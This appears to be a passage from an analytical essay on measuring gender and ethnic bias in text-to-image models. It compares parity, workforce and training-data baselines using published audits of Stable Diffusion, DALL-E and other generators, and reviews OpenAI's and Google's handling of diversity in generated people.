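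Fadahunsi and colleagues also report that the words "software engineer" raised the gender score by 108% for SD 2, 69% for SD 3 and 35% for SD XL. These percentages are weak evidence of which model the words affected most, because no score can exceed 1. SD 3 started at 0.59, so 69% was the largest increase possible. SD XL started at 0.71 and could not have risen by more than 41%.

The figures here come from the conference paper, which Fadahunsi and colleagues revised in August 2025. They have since published a journal version in *Information and Software Technology*, under a title that refers to open-source image generators in general.

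### Rescoring the gender results

The gender score measures distance from parity, and it can also be calculated for real workforces. American developers, 20.3% of whom are women, would score 0.59. The Bulgarian figure of 29% gives 0.42 and the Czech figure of 12% gives 0.76. A model that perfectly copied a national workforce would therefore score between about 0.42 and 0.76, which is clearly biased by the parity standard.

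All three scores for "a software engineer" are far above that range. SD XL came closest to the workforce, but its images showed about 49 men for every woman, compared with about four in the American figures and seven in the Czech ones. Sampling error can't explain the difference. Even if the 20 images for each task were so alike that they counted as one observation, leaving 56 observations per model, a model with a true share of 12% women would have less than a 1% chance of producing one woman or none.

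Most disputes about job codes also leave the conclusion unchanged. It would change only if women made up about 2% of the engineers in the reference population, and no national figure is close to that. Women may well be rarer among Czech software developers than among Czech ICT specialists in general, but their share would have to be about a sixth of the published ICT figure to change the conclusion.

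The scores for "a person" lead to a different result. All three lie between 0.42 and 0.76, and SD 3's score equals that of the US developer workforce. An auditor who used parity as the baseline would report that SD 3's images had about 30 percentage points too few women, while one who used the US workforce would report an almost perfect match.

That match is weak evidence that SD 3 represents developers accurately, because the prompts never mention developers. Someone who writes emails or has meetings could have almost any office job, and women make up about 47% of American workers. The developer figure is a plausible reference for "commits code" but a poor one for "helps others". No official statistic gives the share of women among people who perform each of these 56 tasks.

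SD 3's 20.5% also averages very different results across tasks. For 20 of the 56 tasks, including fixing bugs and reviewing pull requests, the score was 1.00, meaning every figure had the same perceived gender. For writing emails and performing support tasks, it was 0.10, close to an even split. A task list with more emails and fewer pull requests would have produced more women from the same model, and the result would no longer have matched the American figure.

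The formula also does not show the direction of each imbalance. SD 3's scores for the separate tasks average about 0.70, compared with 0.59 for all its images together, because a task with mostly women raises the average of the task scores but brings the pooled images closer to parity. At least four tasks must have produced more women than men, but the published scores do not show which ones.

Comparing the two wordings with each other shows the effect of the job title without any outside reference. The tasks are identical, so the title accounts for the fall in women's share from 20.5% to about zero in SD 3. Under parity, any fall is an error, but under a workforce baseline some decline is correct, because women make up a smaller share of developers than of all workers. A decline to between 0% and 2% is too large under either standard.

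### What the ethnicity score leaves out

The ethnicity score uses only the largest and the smallest share. It would be 0.70 both for a set with 70% White and 30% Asian figures and for one with 70% Asian, 15% White and 15% Black figures. The score therefore does not show which group dominates or how the groups in the middle are represented.

Images that exactly matched the demographics of American developers would score badly on this scale. Fadahunsi and colleagues sorted BLIP's labels into Arab, Asian, Black, White and other, and counted Hispanic figures as White. In the 2024 American Community Survey, 51.6% of developers were White, and adding every Hispanic developer would raise that to at most about 59%. The smallest group's share would be close to zero, so the workforce would score about 0.5 to 0.6. SD 3 scored 0.56 with "a person", although its mix of groups may have been quite different.

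Workforce figures also change the ranking of the models. With "a software engineer" in the prompt, SD 3 had the lowest ethnicity score and SD 2 the next lowest. The paper describes SD 3 as slightly biased towards Asian figures. But a score of 0.69 requires the largest group, here Asian figures, to make up at least 69% of the images. That is at least 35 points above the Asian share of American developers (33.6%). SD 2's White share was between 86% and about 90%, which is 27 to 38 points too high. SD 2 was therefore probably closer than SD 3 to the make-up of American developers.

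SD XL is far off under either standard, since at least 99% of its software engineers were White. The paper stresses that all the models generated too few images of Black and Arab people. Compared with the American statistics, SD XL underrepresents Asian engineers by even more, since they can have made up at most 1% of its images.

The labelling program may account for part of these results. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace on images from four Stable Diffusion versions, including SD XL, and it labelled only 50.5% of the engineers White. If SD XL's engineers had been 99% White in that audit, the other three versions would have averaged about 34%. That seems unlikely, because DeepFace labelled 57% to 62% of all the people in each version's images White. Different prompts could explain some of the difference, but the two programs probably also differ in which faces they label White. The verdicts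 on ethnicity are therefore much less reliable than those on gender.

### Programmers, cleaners and pilots

Gupta and Brown named the occupation in every prompt, so their audit avoids the main problem with the "person" results. In their 8,000 images from four Stable Diffusion versions, women made up at most 3% of any version's programmers, a quarter of the lowest workforce figure. Their five prompt wordings were also quite different from the "photo portrait" wording that Fadahunsi and colleagues used, so the shortage of women does not come from one phrase.

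OpenAI's GPT-image-1 is the exception. Women make up 20% of its images, with an interval of about 8% to 42%, which excludes parity but contains the whole workforce range. An auditor could call the model biased relative to parity, but could not say whether its images show too few women compared with real programmers.

The claim in the title *Newer Is Not Fairer* also depends partly on the baseline. The table gives each model's average distance from parity (the stereotype score) and its average gap between women's share of the images and their share of the US workforce. The column for male-dominated occupations can be calculated from the other two gaps, since the study had ten occupations of each kind.

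| Model | Stereotype score | Gap, all occupations | Gap, male-dominated | Gap, female-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 28.9 | −27.1 | −13.1 | −41.1 |
| SD 2.1 | 31.5 | −27.6 | −15.4 | −39.8 |
| SDXL | 32.5 | −31.2 | −16.5 | −45.9 |
| SD 3 Medium | 29.1 | −20.4 | −14.8 | −26.0 |

SD 3 Medium was almost seven points better than SD 1.5 when measured against the workforce, but no better when measured against parity. It drew more women in occupations such as teaching and social work, which brought the images closer to the workforce. However, once women make up more than 50% of the images for an occupation, each additional woman makes the parity score worse. The newer model was no better by either standard for male-dominated occupations, which include programming.

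The parity and workforce baselines clearly disagree on pilots. Women are 9% of American pilots, and they made up 12% to 20% of the pilots in images from the three older models but only 2% in those from SD 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown call this a notable regression, which is true if the aim is parity. Measured against the workforce, the older models overrepresented women by 3 to 11 percentage points and SD 3 Medium underrepresented them by 7, so the size of the error hardly changed.

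For cleaners, the reference share of women can differ by 60 percentage points within one country's statistics. Women were 8% to 20% of the cleaners generated by the four Stable Diffusion models. That is 9 to 21 points too low if "cleaner" means a janitor (29% women), 69 to 81 points too low if it means a maid or housekeeper (89%), and 26 to 38 points too low against the weighted average of 46%. The models show too few women under all three baselines, but the size of the shortfall depends on which one is used.

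GPT-image-1's images of cleaners do not support even that conclusion. Seven of the 20 (35%) showed women, which is above the 29% share for janitors and below the other two references. With so few images, the difference from either 29% or 46% could easily be chance. Images of software engineers are easier to judge than images of cleaners, because the share of women differs by only a few points across the plausible job codes.

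### American and global references for 13 models

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* compares generated images with both the American and the global workforce, and the size of the error depends on which is used. Across the 25 stereotypically male professions in the audit, the models overrepresented men by about 12 percentage points compared with the American workforce and 8.5 compared with the global one. The audit cannot give a reliable share for software developers alone, because its 965 images include only one for nearly every combination of model and profession.

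The workforce figures are less reliable than official statistics. The author asked four language models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, for the percentage of men in each profession and took the median of their answers. For a typical profession, the answers had a standard deviation of about four percentage points for the US and five for the world. Averaging over 25 professions reduces random errors, but not mistakes that the language models share. The global figures are more doubtful than the US ones because the International Labour Organization's groups are too broad to give a separate figure for each of 75 professions. The author also works for Aymara, the company whose software generated the prompts and labelled the images.

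The shift between the two references is still plausible. In all three groups of professions, men's share of the global workforce was about three percentage points higher than their share of the American one, so a skew towards men looks smaller against the global reference.

The paper wrongly reports that, for stereotypically female professions, the models drew 5.6 percentage points fewer men than the American workforce has. Men appeared in 22.5% of those images but make up 17.0% of those workers, so the models drew more men. The minus sign in the results seems to mean that women's majority was smaller in the images than in the workforce. The models enlarged male majorities and slightly shrank female ones, although the second difference was within the range of chance. This pattern fits an overall tilt towards men better than a general exaggeration of stereotypes.

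Which model does best depends on the baseline. Amazon's Nova Canvas was closest to parity, and the study gives it the highest fairness score. But women appeared in 36% of its images for male professions, while they make up about 19% of the American workforce in those professions. Google's Imagen 4 Fast was much closer to the workforce share, with women in 12% of its images for the same professions.

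Imagen 4 Fast's amplification score also changed sign, from +0.6% with American figures to −2.0% with global ones. Each score averages two opposite errors, so a value near zero does not mean that the model was accurate. With the American reference, the model exaggerated the imbalance in male professions by about 22% and understated it in female professions by about 21%.

### The training data as the reference

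Using the training data as the baseline shows whether a model exaggerates patterns in that data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports the best-known test of this kind, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training images are public.

They chose 62 occupations and sampled 500 training images for each by searching for captions that contained its name. They then generated 500 images with each of four neutral prompts and labelled both sets with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For each occupation, with G as the percentage of women in the generated images and T as the percentage in the training images, the formula was

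amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

On average, the generated images were 12.6 points further from parity than the training images. But about 60% of the training captions revealed the person's gender through a name, a pronoun or a word such as "woman", whereas the prompts never did. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

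A model learns which images go with which captions. In the paper's example, women made up about 40% of engineers where the caption indicated gender and about 10% where it did not. If the two kinds of caption are equally common, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images. A model that reproduced its data perfectly would still draw about 10% women for "an engineer", because that prompt, like the second kind of caption, does not indicate gender. Comparing this 10% with the overall 25% would make the model appear to amplify the imbalance by 15 points when it had only matched its data.

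Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were closer to the prompts. The results below are for version 1.4.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification, points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions that do not reveal gender | 8.7 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Similar captions that do not reveal gender | 4.4 |
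| Captions reused word for word as prompts | 0.7 |

Choosing different training images for the comparison thus reduced the measured amplification by about two-thirds, from 12.6 to 4.4 points. The last row is a lower bound because many of those prompts specified which gender to draw. When only the captions that did not reveal gender were reused as prompts, amplification was 2.1 points.

The averages leave out occupations in which the majority switched between the training images and the generated ones. For example, women were 30% of writers in the training data but 73% of those version 1.4 generated for one of the prompts. The discrepancy is large, but it reverses the original imbalance rather than exaggerating it, so the formula does not suit such cases.

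Women were 23.0% of programmers in the training images but at most 1% of those that either version generated, whichever prompt was used. That is an amplification of about 22 to 23 points, nearly twice the average of 12.6. Adjustment lowers the average to 4.4, but the paper gives no adjusted figure for programmers, so we can't assume that theirs falls similarly. The amplification would vanish only if women were almost absent from training images of programmers with captions like the prompts. That seems unlikely, since women were about 10% of engineers even when the caption did not mention gender.

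The result for engineers depends heavily on the prompt. In the paper's full results, women make up 20.6% of the engineers in the training images, somewhat below the 25% in its example. Version 1.5 generated 10.6% women for "a photo of the face of" an engineer, close to the share in training images whose captions do not reveal gender. For the other three prompts it generated 0% to 1.6%, well below that share. The apparent amplification in the paper's example therefore disappears for only one of the four prompts.

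Across the occupations, amplification in version 1.4 with the wording "a portrait photo of" was 17.6 points at first and 8.7 after both adjustments, compared with 1.1 to 4.1 for the other prompts. Women made up 9% of attorneys with this wording and 65% with "at work". Fadahunsi and colleagues began every prompt with "photo portrait", so the share of women they found for "a person", 14.5% to 26.5%, may be lower than other wordings would have given. However, their models were newer, and the word "portrait" can have made little difference for software engineers, since Gupta and Brown found almost no women with other wordings.

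*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines how image-generation settings affect the gender of lawyers in Stable Diffusion's pictures. It measures only how the pictures change from one setting to another, without estimating a baseline from the training data, because the captions in that data differ too much from the prompts.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They labelled about 200 million people in a public collection of images and captions. For more than 2,000 social categories, including many occupations, they calculated women's share of the images whose captions contained the category's name. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 to generate 100 usable images per category, where possible. In a linear fit, women's share of the training images accounted for about 64% of the variation in their share of the generated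 images.

This is good evidence that the training data shape whom the model draws, but it doesn't measure amplification. If a model halved women's share in every category, a straight line would predict its output perfectly, even though the model underrepresented women in every category. Girrbach and colleagues kept captions that reveal gender, so the objection to the first row of the table applies to their data too. The two versions were trained on parts of a larger collection, which the researchers expected to be similar to the one they labelled.

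People outside the company can compare a model's images with its training data mainly for older versions of Stable Diffusion, because the training data for most newer models is not public. Stability AI trained SD XL on a private dataset, and OpenAI has not published the data behind its image models.

### The results against all three references

Not every model draws too few women. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, DALL-E 3 drew 65% women for "an AI researcher", compared with a cited workforce share of 26%, and drew more women than men in 28 of 30 professions. The system rewrote the prompts before generating the images, often adding a gender and an ethnicity, which probably explains much of the result. *The Digital Mirror* found a strong tilt towards men in the same model's images, so results may depend as much on how a researcher accesses a model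 as on which model it is. The first study had only 50 images per profession, enough to show that 65% is above 26% but barely enough to distinguish it from 50%.

Entezami and colleagues generated single-person images for software engineering courses. GPT Image 2's results fall below the lower end of the workforce range, while Imagen 4's fall above that lower end. The researchers found no significant preference for men in GPT Image 2's group images compared with parity, but those images would have too many women compared with a workforce baseline.

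The table compares the main results. "Too few" and "too many" describe women's share of the images. The workforce range is 12% to 29% women, except for the 25 male professions, where it is 15.5% (the global share) to 18.9% (the American share). A dash means that no researcher has measured women's share of the relevant training images.

| Images | Women, % | Against parity | Against the workforce range | Against training data | Same verdict throughout? |
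|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, programmers (Seshadri; Gupta and Brown) | 0–1 | Too few | Too few | Too few against all captions, probably also against similar ones | Yes |
| SD 2, SD XL and SD 3, "a software engineer" (Fadahunsi) | 0–2 | Too few | Too few | — | Yes, for the two tested |
| SD 2.1, SDXL and SD 3 Medium, programmers (Gupta and Brown) | 0–3 | Too few | Too few | — | Yes, for the two tested |
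| 13 models, 25 male professions (*Automated Evaluation*) | 7 | Too few | Too few | — | Yes, for the two tested |
| GPT Image 2, one person (Entezami) | 7 | Too few | Too few, though chance could explain the gap from 12% | — | Probably |
| Imagen 4, one person (Entezami) | 16 | Too few | Within the range | — | No |
| GPT-image-1, programmers, 20 images (Gupta and Brown) | 20 | Too few | Within the range | — | No |
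| SD 2, SD XL and SD 3, "a person" (Fadahunsi) | 14–27 | Too few | Within the range, but no occupation named | — | No |
| DALL-E 3, AI researchers (*Evaluating and comparing*) | 65 | Too many, but only just | Too many | — | Yes, for the two tested |

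## Arguments for and against the workforce as the standard

Results such as Imagen 4's, where women made up 16% of the people shown alone, are judged differently depending on whether the standard is parity or the workforce. More precise labour statistics would not resolve which standard to use, because the disagreement is about what the pictures should do.

### The case for the workforce

The main argument for using the workforce as the standard is accuracy. If women are about a fifth of the people who write software, a set of pictures with 2% or 50% women gives a false impression of the profession. The workforce figures are also public, so developers and their critics can check the same number, and AI companies don't have to invent a target. Anyone who rejects the statistics has to propose another number and defend it.

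The workforce standard has real advantages, but they are smaller than they look. An auditor still has to choose a country, a year and a job code, and each choice can change the target. The target also changes with the labour market. Women's share of American computing jobs fell by about nine percentage points between 1992 and 2024, and under the workforce standard that fall would have been a reason to draw fewer women.

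Smith and colleagues add that treating a match with real-world statistics as fair is a value judgement, just as treating equal shares as fair is. A defender of the workforce standard could reply that accuracy and fairness are different aims, and that the statistics are a standard only for accuracy. This reply works best for pictures meant to inform people about a profession as it is now.

*Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026) takes a similar view and judges the images according to their use. Men were 69% of the doctors in the generated images, compared with 73% of American ophthalmologists and 71% of Canadian ones. The images show slightly too many women for an article about the profession today, but they might show too few for a leaflet that encourages students to apply.

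### The case for parity

Fadahunsi and colleagues chose parity because they think image models should counteract existing imbalances. Their argument holds only if pictures influence what people think about an occupation, and if pictures should not repeat the present mix of people in it, for example because that mix partly results from past exclusion.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, make a related argument about ambition, citing earlier research suggesting that girls who see women in technical jobs may become more interested in such careers. On this view, pictures of software engineers serve partly to encourage people to enter the profession, so they need not match the proportions of the current workforce.

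One objection to balanced pictures is that they can mislead. If a company where 10% of the engineers are women illustrates its website with generated teams that are half women, applicants might think the company is more mixed than it is. Defenders of parity could answer that nobody reads an illustration as a statistic. That answer would also weaken the case against all-male pictures, unless pictures influence people in some other way, such as by shaping the kind of person they associate with the job or the careers they can imagine for themselves.

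### Whether skewed pictures change beliefs

In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson tested whether image search results change people's estimates of the percentage of women in various occupations. Participants made a first estimate, then made a second one two weeks later after seeing search results in which the researchers had changed the mix of women and men. On average, the pictures accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. If that figure works like a weight in an average, replacing a set of pictures showing 20% women with one showing 50% would raise a person's estimate by about two percentage points.

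*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that compared pictures with text. In it, 423 people from a nationally representative American sample completed the task. Participants used either Google Images or Google News to search for descriptions of 22 occupations, drawn at random from a list of 54, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they most associated with the occupation, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

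The pictures people found were much more gendered than the texts, by 0.42 on a scale of strength from 0 to 1. The participants' own associations were 0.06 stronger after searching for images than after searching for text, and also 0.06 stronger than in the control group. If the scale measured gender split, 0.06 would be the difference between an occupation with 60% men and one with 63%. The effect was statistically clear but small on average, and larger for some occupations. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

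Guilbeault and colleagues also used a reaction-time test to measure how strongly people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger link than the control group, and still did three days later. But the difference from the text group was not significant, and researchers disagree about how reliable such tests are. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive.

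This experiment supports the claim that pictures strengthen gender associations, but it provides little evidence about which mix of pictures would be best. The researchers varied whether people saw pictures or text, and the participants chose which pictures to upload. Nobody saw a set that the researchers had matched to the workforce or split evenly between men and women.

In their study of gender, AlDahoul and colleagues controlled the mix of men and women in generated images. Participants looked at six pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Some saw six men, and others saw three women and three men. Both groups then estimated the percentage of men in that profession in the US, as did another 135 people who saw no pictures. The all-male set is close to what an unmodified model produces. In 10,000 pictures of programmers from Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers' classifier labelled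 only 0.6% as women.

Participants who saw only men gave higher estimates than those who saw no pictures, and participants who saw an even split gave lower ones. In a parallel study of race, pictures of people from six ethnic groups lowered the estimated share of White people, but pictures of six White faces did not significantly raise it. Describing the pictures as AI-generated rather than as an artist's work made no significant difference. AlDahoul and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium effect, about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a small effect of the label.

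The paper describes the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but they are only more accurate if people's original estimates were too high. This was probably true for two of the three professions. According to BLS, women are a majority of American accountants and auditors, and of the combined group of tailors, dressmakers and sewers, so an even split is much closer to the workforce in these jobs than six men are. For software engineers, an even split overstates women's share by about 30 percentage points, so the same pictures might correct people's beliefs about accountants but distort their beliefs about software engineers.

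These experiments also measured beliefs soon after people saw a few pictures, whereas real users may see such pictures for years. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) suggests that repetition matters. In one experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, then saw an algorithm's answer. When the algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points, people's own later estimates rose by about two points. In a follow-up with longer exposure, the shift was about five points and grew over time.

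The same study gives some support to the workforce standard. When the algorithm's answers were correct, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People apparently learn from accurate examples, not only from biased ones, although judging dots is very different from judging professions. The researchers also showed participants Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were White men. Participants then more often picked a White man as the person likely to be a financial manager.

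These experiments are fairly good evidence that one-sided pictures change people's beliefs a little. That counts against a model that draws only male software engineers, whichever standard one prefers. None of the experiments shows whether a set with one woman in six, roughly the workforce share, does more harm than a set with three in six. Researchers could test this by adding a one-in-six set to AlDahoul and colleagues' design and choosing only occupations where women are a minority. That test would still measure only beliefs, while the argument about ambition depends on what people later study and which jobs they apply for.

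### Why a neutral prompt has no single true composition

The accuracy argument assumes that the pictures have a particular workforce to match. But the prompt "a software engineer" specifies no country or year, and the job title covers several official job codes. A user in Prague and a user in Sofia could type the same words and have different workforces in mind. A novelist who wants a picture of an invented character may have no workforce in mind.

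Missing information of this kind does not make every answer equally good. Let sₖ be women's share of each population that the prompt could refer to, and let wₖ be the proportion of users who mean that population. The share for the prompt as a whole is then

s = Σ wₖ sₖ

Nobody knows the weights, but they are never negative and add up to 1, so the weighted average lies between the smallest and the largest sₖ. If the possible populations have between 12% and 29% women, no set of weights can produce 2%. Economists call this partial identification because the data determine a range for a quantity but not its exact value.

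The range depends on which populations are included. If some users mean software testers by "software engineer", the upper limit rises to about 50%, because about half of testers in the American survey are women, while the lower limit stays at 12%. It is therefore safer to conclude that a model draws too few women than that it draws too many.

For some job titles, the range of possible workforce figures is too wide to be much use. Gupta and Brown matched "scientist" to a broad American category in which 48% of workers are women, although women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. If 30% of the scientists in a model's images were women, an auditor could not say whether that was too few without knowing what kind of scientist the users had in mind. Software engineering is an easier case, because women are a clear minority in nearly all the populations that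 the title could reasonably cover.

Both the workforce standard and parity are also difficult to apply when a user asks for only one picture, as many do. A picture of one engineer cannot be 20% or 50% female, so both standards concern how often a model draws a woman over many requests.

The few pictures each user sees can differ considerably from the model's average. If a model drew women 20.3% of the time, independently for each picture, about 40% of users who asked for four pictures would get four men. If it drew women half the time, about 6% would. A developer concerned about the effect on each user might therefore prefer a higher proportion of women than the workforce has, even though the overall proportion would then be less accurate.

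### Equal shares of which groups

Parity requires a list of groups, even though it seems to need no statistics. Most auditors use two gender groups, so the target is 50% women. If an auditor added a third category for androgynous figures and gave it an equal share, the target for women would fall to a third.

The problem is larger for ethnicity. The table shows what equal shares would mean under the categories in three studies. The last column adds up the groups from East, South and Southeast Asia.

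| Whose categories | Groups | Equal share for each, % | Total for Asian groups, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fadahunsi and colleagues, without "other" | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 7 | 14 | 43 |

The differences come from how the researchers grouped Asian people. Fadahunsi and colleagues put Indian and other Asian figures in one group, AlDahoul and colleagues used two groups, and OpenAI used three. If a third of the people in a set of pictures looked Asian, that share would be too high, right or too low, depending on which list of groups was used.

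Splitting a group into subgroups does not change its total share of the workforce. If a third of developers are Asian, the shares of the Asian subgroups add up to a third however many subgroups the statistics list. This is an advantage over parity, although workforce figures still depend on who counts as Asian.

Defenders of parity could respond by choosing broad groups and explaining the choice. They could also settle for a weaker aim, such as a minimum share of the images for every group. This avoids the claim that all groups should be equally common, but somebody still has to choose the minimum.

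### Letting the user declare a target

Nizam and Davis leave the choice of standard to the user, who selects a target such as equal shares, American statistics, global statistics or a custom mix. A language model looks up the figures if necessary and records its sources and its confidence in them. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among these prompts according to the target. An auditor can check whether the pictures match the user's target.

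To measure the match, Nizam and Davis use

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where qᵢ is group i's share in the target and pᵢ is its share in the pictures. They tested the system on 30 occupations with equal shares as the target, and sorted the resulting faces into light, medium and dark skin. For their main model, the average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. An error of 0.129 would result from a split of about 59%, 33% and 8%, and an error of 0.030 from about 46%, 33% and 21%. The improvement is large, but an error of 0.030 can still leave one group with twice the share of another.

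Declaring the target in advance stops an auditor from looking at the results first and then choosing the baseline that makes the model look best or worst. But a good match shows only that the system followed instructions. Stable Diffusion 3 generated no women as software engineers in Fadahunsi and colleagues' audit, so it would match a target of 100% men perfectly. Nizam and Davis do not claim that any target is correct, and they warn that people could use the system to exclude a group.

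Most users will never declare a target, so the system also needs a default. In their experiments, Nizam and Davis used global statistics where available and equal skin-tone shares otherwise. Their default is therefore a workforce standard for some prompts and parity for others, and it needs to be justified just as a fixed standard would.

Rounding also causes a practical problem for small requests. Nizam and Davis's system multiplies each target share by the number of pictures and rounds the result. With a target of 20% women, a request for one picture gives 0.2 women, which rounds to zero, so every user who asked for a single picture would get a man. AlDahoul and colleagues instead trained 12 variants of Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six ethnic groups and two genders, and their system picks a variant at random for each picture according to the target. A user who asked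 for one picture would then get a woman a fifth of the time. In a set of 20, however, the number of women would typically vary between one and seven, whereas Nizam and Davis's system would request exactly four.

Both methods depend on the model drawing the requested kind of person. AlDahoul and colleagues aimed for equal shares of women and men and of six ethnic groups. In their pictures of computer engineers, 49.8% looked female, almost exactly the 50% target. But their classifier labelled 21.7% of the engineers Indian and only 7.4% Latino, when the target for each group was 16.7%. The classifier may explain part of that gap, since the researchers note that Latino faces can resemble White and Middle Eastern ones.

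Prompts that name a group can also fail outright. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,831 scenes for which one model, Qwen-Image, tends to draw a stereotype. For each scene, they wrote a neutral prompt, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. In scenes where all three pictures from the neutral prompt showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite only 54% of the time. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man in every sampled picture.

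This weakens a common defence of skewed defaults, that users who want a woman can ask for one. If only 54% of such requests worked for software engineers, a user who declared a target of 20% women would get about 11%. The real success rate may be higher, because Dai and colleagues chose scenes with a strong stereotype and included attributes that are harder to draw than gender. They tested Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, and newer models may also follow explicit requests more reliably.

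### From a target to a pass mark

Even people who agree on a target may disagree about how close a model has to come. Smith and colleagues use "target fairness" for a standard that specifies an ideal and measures a model's distance from it. "Threshold fairness" also requires a rule for how much distance is acceptable. They consider a target enough for exploratory studies and comparisons between models. But when a developer or researcher claims that a model is fair, or fit to release, Smith and colleagues expect a pass mark that was set in advance and allows for sampling and labelling errors.

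The distinction between target and threshold fairness can be hard to apply. Naik and Nushi counted how many occupations came within five percentage points of American statistics. Smith and colleagues list that study as target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another. The five-point band looks like a threshold, but Naik and Nushi used it to describe their results. To set a pass mark, they would also have had to specify how many occupations must fall within the band.

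An auditor's verdict depends as much on the exact wording of the rule as on the width of the band. If the auditor allows five percentage points on either side of the American figure of 20.3%, the band runs from 15.3% to 25.3%. Women were 15.8% of the 114 people whom Imagen 4 showed alone in a picture, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 24% if the pictures are independent. The table shows the verdict under three possible rules.

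| Rule | Result for Imagen 4 |
|---|---|
| The observed share lies within the band | Pass |
| The interval includes the target of 20.3% | Pass |
| The whole interval lies within the band | Fail |

The second rule has a serious flaw, because small audits have wide intervals, which make them easier to pass. A model that drew only men could pass with ten pictures. The third rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and rewards larger audits. It is also demanding, because a model whose true share was exactly 20.3% would need about 700 independent pictures to have an 80% chance of passing.

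The target can also be a range of workforce figures, widened at each end if necessary. The auditor reports a failure when the whole interval lies outside the range, a pass when it all lies inside, and an undecided result otherwise. With a range, the auditor does not have to treat one country's figure as the right one, but still has to justify the range.

Smith and colleagues also warn that a model can reach a numerical target and still treat a group badly. For example, half the software engineers in a set of pictures could be women, but the women might all be taking notes while the men write code. A test based only on counts would not detect this, so auditors who claim more than a balanced count need to examine what the people in the pictures are doing.

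### What OpenAI and Google have done

Developers have mostly avoided committing to either the workforce or parity. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early version in which the people pictured were mainly White, young and female. The company responded by changing how ChatGPT rewrites vague prompts, so that they describe a wider range of people. It gave no target shares and acknowledged that the results might not match the population of any culture or region.

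Rewriting prompts also had side effects. Early versions sometimes added people the user had not asked for, or gave human features to non-human things. OpenAI scored set-ups on how closely they followed its intended behaviour, using a scale that is meaningful only for comparing them. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting step could raise it to 77.1. OpenAI released the version without the second step because it was faster and simpler.

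In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's generation of pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users who asked for historical figures, such as German soldiers in 1943 or the founders of the United States, had received racially diverse groups. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts for which a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature in August 2024.

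The episode is a good argument against applying diversity to every prompt, but a weaker one against parity for neutral prompts. Unlike "a software engineer", "a German soldier in 1943" refers to a population whose make-up historians know fairly well, so a developer could consistently aim for accuracy with the soldier and a balanced mix with the engineer.

In its March 2025 report on the image generator built into GPT-4o, OpenAI measured how often the people in pictures for prompts such as "the founding fathers" had the expected attributes. The new generator scored 97%, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. However, everyone described by one of these prompts is expected to have the same attributes. The test does not cover a prompt such as "a software engineer in Prague in 2025", which names a real population that includes both women and men.

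OpenAI generated 20 images for each neutral prompt and reported two main measures of variety. The first was the percentage of prompts that produced more than one gender. The second was Shannon entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone belongs to one group and 1 means all groups have equal shares. OpenAI wrote that it had no single "correct" balance in mind, but it also said it would try to raise both measures and use them to track progress.

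The table shows how the two measures would treat a single prompt with different true shares of women.

| Women, % | Chance that 20 pictures include both women and men, % | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 92 | 0.53 |
| 20.3 | 99 | 0.73 |
| 29 | 99.9 | 0.87 |
| 50 | Almost 100 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 99 | 0.72 |

A model that matched American developers would do almost as well on the first measure as one that drew equal numbers of women and men, so that measure does not imply parity. Entropy, by contrast, keeps rising until the shares are equal. As long as a model draws very few women, raising the entropy brings it closer to both the workforce and parity standards. Once women's share passes the workforce figure, a further increase is progress only by the parity standard. OpenAI said it expected neither extreme, but it named no value at which it would stop.

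The average gender entropy for pictures of individuals was 0.27, up from 0.17 for DALL·E 3. The generator was still so far from equal shares that the choice between the two standards hardly mattered for many prompts. The choice would matter much more for pictures of groups, where entropy had reached 0.95.

Higher entropy can also hide losses for particular groups. For pictures of individuals, the average entropy for race rose from 0.13 to 0.36, mainly because the White share fell from 90% to 67% and the Black share rose from almost nothing to 19%. The East Asian share fell from 7% to 2% over the same change of model. An auditor checking whether the pictures had become more like US software engineers, a third of whom are Asian, would need each group's share.

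OpenAI's long-term aim was to adapt images for neutral prompts to the user's location. This would bring its approach closer to a workforce standard, since a user in Bulgaria might then see more women as software engineers than a user in Czechia would. But location may not match what the user means, since someone in Prague may be preparing a presentation for colleagues in California.

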